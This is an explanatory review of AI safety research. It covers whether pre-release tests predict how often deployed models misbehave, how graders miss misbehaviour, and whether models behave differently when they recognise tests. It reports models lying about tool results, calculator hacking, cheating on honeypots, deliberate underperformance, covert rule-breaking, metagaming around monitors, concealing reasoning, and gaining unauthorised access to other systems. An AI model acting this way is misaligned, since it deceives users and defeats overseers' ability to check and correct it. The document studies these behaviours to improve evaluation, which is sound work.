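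People who use AI for their work may give it at least as much attention. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each important choice, a coin flip secretly determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

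The specialists had less reason to resist than people whose political views a chatbot attacks, because both options were reasonable. This was also a laboratory study, but an agent that helps with every step of an analysis has many chances to influence it in the field too. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That reasoning barely applies to advice people seek out and rely on.

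### When a small average still matters

A small effect can decide a close vote. Suppose one million people vote, a chatbot talks to 5% of them, and 10% of those people switch from the opponent to the candidate it supports. Then 5,000 people, or 0.5% of voters, change their vote. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point.

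Opinion points do not convert directly into votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support probably still votes against the policy, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 may change sides. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the assigned policy supported it immediately after talking to AI. Some would have returned to opposing it before an election, and an opposing campaign with its own chatbot could cancel part of the gain.

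A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. An average shift of half a point could mean that 5% of the population moved by 10 points or that 1% moved by 50. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that less politically informed people were the easiest to persuade, and that the largest shift concerned a state ballot measure. If a campaign can identify such people and get them to reply, it does not need to reach many others. To detect such a concentrated effect, a field study would have to report how far the most affected people moved, and it would need far more participants than a study of the average.

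## Do safety tests predict how often a released model misbehaves?

Tests made of difficult prompts greatly overstate how often a released model misbehaves, and they only sometimes predict whether the next model will misbehave more or less often. Replaying real conversations with a new model before release gives far more realistic rates. But in the one detailed study of this method, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

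Developers want a test to predict how often a released model will misbehave in a given way, such as 60 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses. They also want it to predict whether the next model will misbehave more or less than the last, and to reveal new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The same test can do one of these well and another poorly.

### Why difficult prompts overstate the level

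The average effect of a persuasion campaign depends on how many people have the conversation. In the same way, the rate at which a model misbehaves depends on how often users put it in situations where it fails:

field rate = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of the model's responses that occur in the first situation, and f₁ is the share of those responses in which it misbehaves. The formula is true by definition if the situations cover all use and do not overlap.

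As an invented example, suppose that 0.1% of a model's responses go to users who try to provoke it, and that it misbehaves in 20% of those responses and 0.01% of the rest. Per 100,000 responses, that makes 20 provoked failures and about 10 others, so the field rate is 30 per 100,000. A test made up only of provocations would give a rate of 20%, more than 600 times the field rate. The test correctly measures the misbehavior rate under provocation but gives provocation a weight of 100% instead of 0.1%.

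A model can also do better on the same test but misbehave more often in the field. If the next model fails on 10% of provocations, half as often as the first model, but on 0.03% of everything else, the field rate rises from 30 to 40 per 100,000. The field rate can also change when the model stays the same. If the share of provocations doubles, the first model's rate rises to 50 per 100,000.

OpenAI regularly tests new models on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report the results alongside the rates in real use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21.0% of the challenging prompts, or 21,000 per 100,000, but in 63.4 per 100,000 responses to ordinary users, a ratio of about 330 to 1. The table gives the figures for all nine categories that have both measurements, with the ratio for the previous model,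 GPT-5.2, in the last column.

| Category | GPT-5.4, challenging prompts | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses in use | Ratio, GPT-5.4 | Ratio, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 | 800 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 940 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 340 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 130 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 80 |
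| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 | 44 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 | 580 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the test failure rates by a single number doesn't give accurate field rates for every category. Dividing by 330 gives the right rate for harassment, but almost four times the actual rate for violence and less than a fifth of the actual rate for sexual content. The test also ranks violence and sexual content in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence.

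Scaling down the test failure rate by a fixed ratio for each category would work for harassment, where the ratio barely changed between the two models. It would fail for self-harm, where the ratio fell by almost two thirds, and for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt but still helped users with illegal conduct 11.4 times per 100,000 responses. A test failure rate of zero means only that the model handled those prompts. Because the prompts come from the failures of earlier models, developers may have fixed these failures while others remained.

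### Forecasting from real conversations

If the test prompts have the same mix of situations as real use, the weights in the formula are right and no discount is needed. This is the idea behind deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, applied to the company's GPT-5 series. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers randomly choose points in recent conversations at which a user has just written to the current model. They keep the conversation up to that point and remove the rest.
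2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader, which is itself a language model, checks each response for every kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. The share of responses with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the same grader checks real responses from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

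The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories on the list concerned harmful content, such as hate or the encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

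The team excluded conversations from business accounts, from software that calls the models directly and from the coding agent Codex, as well as conversations with attached files and those of users who do not let OpenAI use their data. The simulation covers only one response at a time, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model's answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

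The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, which makes it harder to adjust a method, knowingly or not, to fit the results.

### Will the next model be better or worse?

Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Williams and colleagues compared it with the challenging prompts on nine categories over three releases, 27 cases in all. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

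Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties. All four models scored 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again. It is fair to count these as misses because a test that always returns zero can't help compare models. But the problem may be only that one set of prompts had become too easy, and the company could replace that set.

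Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven of ten. The difference comes entirely from help with violent wrongdoing, which became less common in two releases where the challenging prompts had predicted an increase. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance.

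Some of the changes may be partly due to chance. For example, extremist content fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but in samples of about 200,000 conversations, these rates correspond to roughly four cases and two. The study is therefore good evidence that replayed conversations can reveal large changes in direction, but weaker evidence that they are much better at this than a well-maintained set of difficult prompts.

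### How close were the predicted rates?

Forecasts of the rate were typically fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

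The strong correlation is only limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both fabricated facts far more often than they produced extremist content, and any forecast that reflects this difference will correlate strongly with the real rates. A better test is to compare the simulation's forecasts with the simple assumption that each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the old one. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

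| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
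| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from the old model's rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had searched for information.

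Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of harmful content. Most of these errors were modest, but together they suggest that the model produced somewhat more harmful content with real users than in the simulation.

To compare the two forecasts statistically, Williams and colleagues scored each one with a standard formula:

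score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

N is the number of real responses that the grader checked, K is the number of those that showed the misbehaviour, and p is the predicted rate. A lower score is better. The formula heavily penalises a forecast near zero for a misbehaviour that then happens often. It also gives more weight to common misbehaviours, because a given percentage error affects more responses.

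The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 in a test of whether the simulation was better). It scored much better in the category for lying about tools, but worse by almost exactly the same amount in the one for fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered more. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. This comparison favours the simulation, however, because it selects the categories where assuming no change was bound to fail, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. A developer who sees a forecast of a large change still has to decide whether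 the model has changed or the simulation is wrong.

The old model's rates are hard to beat as predictions only when the new model resembles the old one. They cannot reveal a sudden deterioration, and they do not exist for a company's first product or a completely new use. A simulation that is only as accurate on average can still be useful if it occasionally provides a correct warning, as it did with lying about tools.

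Against the challenging prompts, the simulation's forecasts of the level were better in six of nine categories. To make the comparison possible, the researchers first had to convert the test results into field rates. For each category, they fitted this equation to the results of the three earlier models:

ln(field rate) = α × ln(test rate) + β

This adjustment is more flexible than a fixed ratio, but it requires estimating two numbers, α and β, from only three models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test result was zero, which gave a predicted rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

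### Corrections after the results were known

The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts makes the statistical results less certain. OpenAI's announcement describes the forecasts as preregistered, meaning recorded in advance, but there were two versions. The team recorded the first on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and it did not significantly outperform either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

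After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and recorded the new forecasts shown in the table above. These forecasts were blinded, because the team recorded them on April 20, the day before any member looked at the real rates. At first they seemed clearly better than the challenging prompts (p = 0.006) and perhaps better than the old rates (p = 0.20).

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the estimates from the challenging prompts less accurate. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse predictor than it was. With the corrected figures, the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and its apparent advantage over the old rates disappeared.

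Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say that the corrected comparison with the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation. The corrections were clearly right, and they made the method look worse. But only one release has had blinded forecasts, and changing a single number reversed one of the two main comparisons. The conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can check the rates or repeat the analysis.

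### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated model behaves differently from the real one. In the formula for the field rate, the first problem gives the wrong weights (w) and the second the wrong failure rates (f). Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 responded to conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. These have the right mix of requests, so any remaining error must come from the simulation itself:

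forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in extra simulation) × (rate in extra simulation / real rate)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. The two errors can cancel. If using old conversations halves the forecast and an unrealistic simulation doubles it, the forecast will appear exactly right.

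Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced ChatGPT exactly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from ChatGPT's own, a problem they say they have since fixed. Readers can't judge whether the fix works until the researchers publish forecasts for another release.

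Using old conversations caused less trouble than one might expect, given that GPT-5.2's conversations dated from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March. But all these models did similar things for similar users. Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a new model can do much more than the last, because people will then ask it for different things. Even for a single model, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, partly because OpenAI changed the product during that time. The researchers now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

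Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat. An agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and websites at that moment. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, OpenAI therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools by inventing plausible results. The experiment used about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex.

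Without further help, the tool simulator invented results that were easy to recognise. Another model, shown one real and one simulated continuation of the same session, mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

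A simulation that another model cannot distinguish from reality could still produce more or less misbehaviour than real use does. To check this, the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model and found misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. This tests the simulated tools, but not whether the method can forecast how a different model will behave. The study predicts that GPT-5.5 will misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it does not report whether that happened.

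OpenAI has continued to use both the method and the older tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, contains a forecast from simulated Codex sessions and results on challenging prompts.

### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Independent researchers do not have a company's recent conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which volunteers shared in return for free access to early ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on the replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

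These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and also found a clear but loose relationship between the forecasts and the real rates: 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common misbehaviour from a very rare one, but they can't show whether a moderately common one will double.

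The forecasts were worst for six categories of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to be working in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This comparison uses simple ratios, which become very large when a forecast is close to zero, but the difference was also significant on a measure that allows for small numbers of cases. WildChat consists mostly of very short chats, and about two thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages. They therefore contain few situations in which an agent could fail, and replaying them cannot add more.

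Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to identify any misbehaviour in the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

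This agreement doesn't show that either ranking is accurate for real use, because the other companies' field rates are not public. Petri tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat contains mainly everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring a general tendency to make ordinary mistakes. If so, the rankings could agree closely and still be poor evidence about serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that a judge model from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI model produced almost the same order.

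No other developer appears to have published forecasts of misbehaviour rates along with the rates later observed. Other companies mostly describe problems they have already seen. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Such reports show that a behaviour is possible and help others look for it, but readers would need a record of forecasts and outcomes to judge how far to trust a company's next tests.

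### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

A grader with a fixed list can measure only the misbehaviours on that list. In the GPT-5 series, the one important new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ordinary ChatGPT use was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour. Old conversations can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. WildChat conversations provoked calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the older models in those conversations had never done it.

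This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that the audit of real conversations would find no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above 2.86 cases per 100,000, and it found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample, and one rediscovered example is not enough to show that.

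Rare behaviours are less likely to appear in smaller samples. A behaviour with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

New abilities are a harder problem than small samples, because old conversations may contain no opportunity to misuse them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model. OpenAI reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that tests based on real incidents can predict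 the direction of change. The size of the improvement is unknown because OpenAI gives no rates from before and after.

### When the grader misses misbehaviour

The "real" rates in these comparisons are also estimates. A language model checks the conversations, and it can overlook misbehaviour or see it where there is none. For rare behaviours, the result is approximately:

measured rate = true rate × share of cases the grader catches + rate of false alarms

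Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches 80% of these cases but raises 5 false alarms per 100,000 responses. The measured rate is 20 × 0.8 + 5 = 21 per 100,000, which is close to the true rate because the false alarms nearly offset the missed cases. If the next model misbehaves just as often but its misbehavior is harder to detect, so that the grader catches only 40% of cases, the measured rate falls to 13. The developer would report a drop of more than a third even though the true rate had not changed.

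Comparing a forecast with the rate measured in real use will not reveal the grader's errors if the same grader produced both figures. A grader that misses half of all cases of misbehaviour will halve both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two will still agree. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge that the measurements are accurate only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it intends.

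Some categories are defined in terms of the model's reasoning. OpenAI, for example, counts a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates that it is not. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader in their WildChat analysis, the average error across the nine or so categories of misleading behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

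Graders may soon have less reasoning to rely on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow others to monitor a model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

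One such property is the need to write down intermediate steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, so these results show only that graders could miss more misbehaviour.

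In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that the trend will probably continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their reasoning. They found that better basic training and some changes in model design improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that other parts of training can increase its control over what it writes. They call both abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor.

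A developer can check a grader by giving it cases of misbehaviour that people have already identified. AISI did this with an automated monitor for cheating in its tests. The monitor may still miss cases, so AISI describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. This method is limited because people can only supply examples of misbehaviour they have found.

The search can also miss misbehaviour if it leaves out relevant transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned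 about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

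## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Advanced models can usually recognise a safety test. In several experiments, their behaviour changed when researchers told them about the test or altered their awareness of it. Some models behaved better and others worse, so a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it will be in use. The size of this distortion is largely unknown for the newest models.

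People also change their behaviour when researchers watch them. Workers may try harder (the Hawthorne effect), and volunteers may try to please the experimenter. In a trial of a coding assistant, both groups know they are being studied, so much of the effect cancels out when they are compared. Most safety tests have no comparison group, so any change in behaviour caused by the test remains in the result.

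Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. A developer who sees only the tests will release a model that deceives users five times as often as it did in testing. Anthropic gives this as the reason developers risk overestimating a model's safety when it can recognise tests. If the model instead behaves worse in tests, the developer may hold back a safe model or spend months on a problem users would never have encountered, which is a less dangerous mistake.

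Models may even try to please researchers, as some human volunteers do. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to meet a user's expectations, became better at detecting signs of a test. The paper argues that some apparent misbehaviour is a performance for researchers. The training result fits that argument but does not establish it, because it concerns how well the models detected tests, not how they behaved afterwards.

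### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for several things, and a model can show one without the others. Williams and colleagues measured three of them in GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked whether the model wrote in its reasoning, unprompted, that it was in an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or oversee the model.

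| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a test when asked | 98.9–100% (all kinds of test) | 5.38% |
| Mentions an alignment test unprompted | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about grading or oversight | 61.87–76.03% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

On these figures, a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would behave well in nearly all the tests and in about 5% of real conversations. But the figures do not show that GPT-5.2 is such a model. The separate copy answered a direct question after reading the whole transcript, while the model that did the task may never have considered whether it was being tested. Even if it had recognized the test, it might have behaved the same way.

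The tests were also easy to spot. The copy's reasoning mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

Models are worse at telling tests from real use when the transcripts are more varied. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use. The models' AUROC, the probability of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Scores also depended on the wording of the question and on which company's model had produced the real transcripts,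 so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. A simple classifier that read this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the classifier's scores barely correlated with the remarks that did appear. The models may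 often recognise tests without mentioning them. But the classifier might also be reacting to the style of test prompts, even if the model has drawn no conclusion from that style.

Metagaming matters even when a model has no view on whether it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe a model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it if it didn't. Such a model could misbehave in real use whenever it believed that nobody was monitoring it. They traced metagaming in OpenAI's o3 to training meant to improve its abilities. During that training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Reasoning about grading and oversight also increased in more recent training runs.

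### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest way to find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is to mention the test in the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a bias in which a model's values silently shape its answers, and added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

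The paper presents this as evidence that awareness had not caused the original bias, because the sentence should have made no difference if the models had already assumed they were in a test. The bias could therefore also exist in ordinary use, and a test that was easier to recognise would have missed it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found that two models in the same family reacted very differently to a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The models were given a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. A developer who had found the older model insensitive to such a line would have been wrong to assume the same of its successor two months later.

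This result comes from one honeypot and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but other observations in the post support it. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. Its low cheating rate in honeypots may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

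Telling a model that it is being tested may not be enough to change its behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that met a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change how often they made the right decision. Telling them the evaluation's purpose changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

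This may explain why the sentences in the other two experiments had such large effects, since both mentioned behaviour and so revealed part of what the researchers were measuring. It would also mean that the share of tests a model recognises is the wrong measure to focus on, because a model that recognises every test but misjudges their purpose could behave worse than one that recognises none.

### Changing awareness inside the model

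Adding information to a prompt cannot easily undo a model's recognition that it is being tested, so researchers also use steering. They identify a pattern of internal activity associated with tests and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs.

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. When they used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, it wrote code in tests as it would have in real use. They took the steering pattern from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing the trained habit in advance. However, type hints are harmless and easy to count, and a model's reasons for deceiving someone may be harder to isolate.

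Results on released models vary. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to reduce its awareness of being tested, and found it more likely to misbehave in some honeypots. Anthropic repeated this in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, steering made the model cooperate more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

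*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no sign that awareness of being tested was hiding a problem. Steering the open model Qwen3-30B-Thinking against this awareness did not raise its rate of self-preserving answers. The rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with steering in one direction and to 27.0% in the other. Since steering in either direction lowered the rate, the most likely explanation is that it disturbed the model more generally or that the differences were noise.

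*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) finds that a model's internal pattern for evaluation awareness can overlap with its pattern for refusing requests. Weakening awareness may therefore weaken refusal directly, making the model comply with more harmful requests whether or not its view of the situation has changed. The results for Mythos Preview fit this explanation rather well, since refusal affects cooperation with misuse far more than it affects deception. They do not prove it, because awareness itself might also affect some kinds of behaviour more than others.

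Anthropic's newest figures combine test awareness and its effect in one score. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated whether internal activity showed that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the system card gives no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. If awareness affected two fifths of the audit, the overall misbehaviour rate is hard to interpret without that information.

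### Does the effect of safety training survive release?

Test awareness makes the effects of safety training hard to judge, because training may reduce misbehaviour in tests either by changing how the model behaves in general or by making it better at noticing tests. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests, but the models' reasoning often mentioned the tests, and experiments on that reasoning showed that awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness caused part of the drop.

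The size of that part depends on how often the model recognises a test and on what it does in each case:

test rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Here a is the share of tests the model recognises, r₁ is its rate of covert action in those tests, and r₂ is its rate in the rest. For example, if a model recognised 25% of tests and acted covertly in 2% of those and 10% of the rest, its overall rate in tests would be 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%.

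Suppose training only makes the model better at recognising tests, so that it now recognises 75% of them. The test rate falls to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. In real use, where hardly anything looks like a test, the model still acts covertly about 10% of the time. Now suppose training instead leaves recognition at 25% but halves both rates of covert action. The test rate again falls to 4%, but the rate in real use falls to about 5%. Test results therefore improve equally in both cases, even though only the second kind of training reduces covert action after release.

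Testers could tell these cases apart by looking only at tests the model did not recognise, if they knew which those were. The model's stated reasoning only partly reveals this. In one scenario from Schoen and colleagues, an agent records readings above a permitted limit and has a reason to falsify them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that an early version of o3, before any safety training, misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, and the released model in 0.7%. Metagaming also fell, from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%.

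Stated metagaming cannot explain the released model's good behaviour, since about 97% of the samples contained none. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned not to write such thoughts down. In another scenario, where o3 learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it, safety training made behaviour worse even in the test. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples, and metagaming more than doubled.

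Results from newer models do not settle whether awareness of being tested changes behavior. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, while misbehaving less than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures. The two changes may be unrelated, but test awareness could also explain some of the improvement. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, published the same month, reports significant test awareness that the model did not always state.

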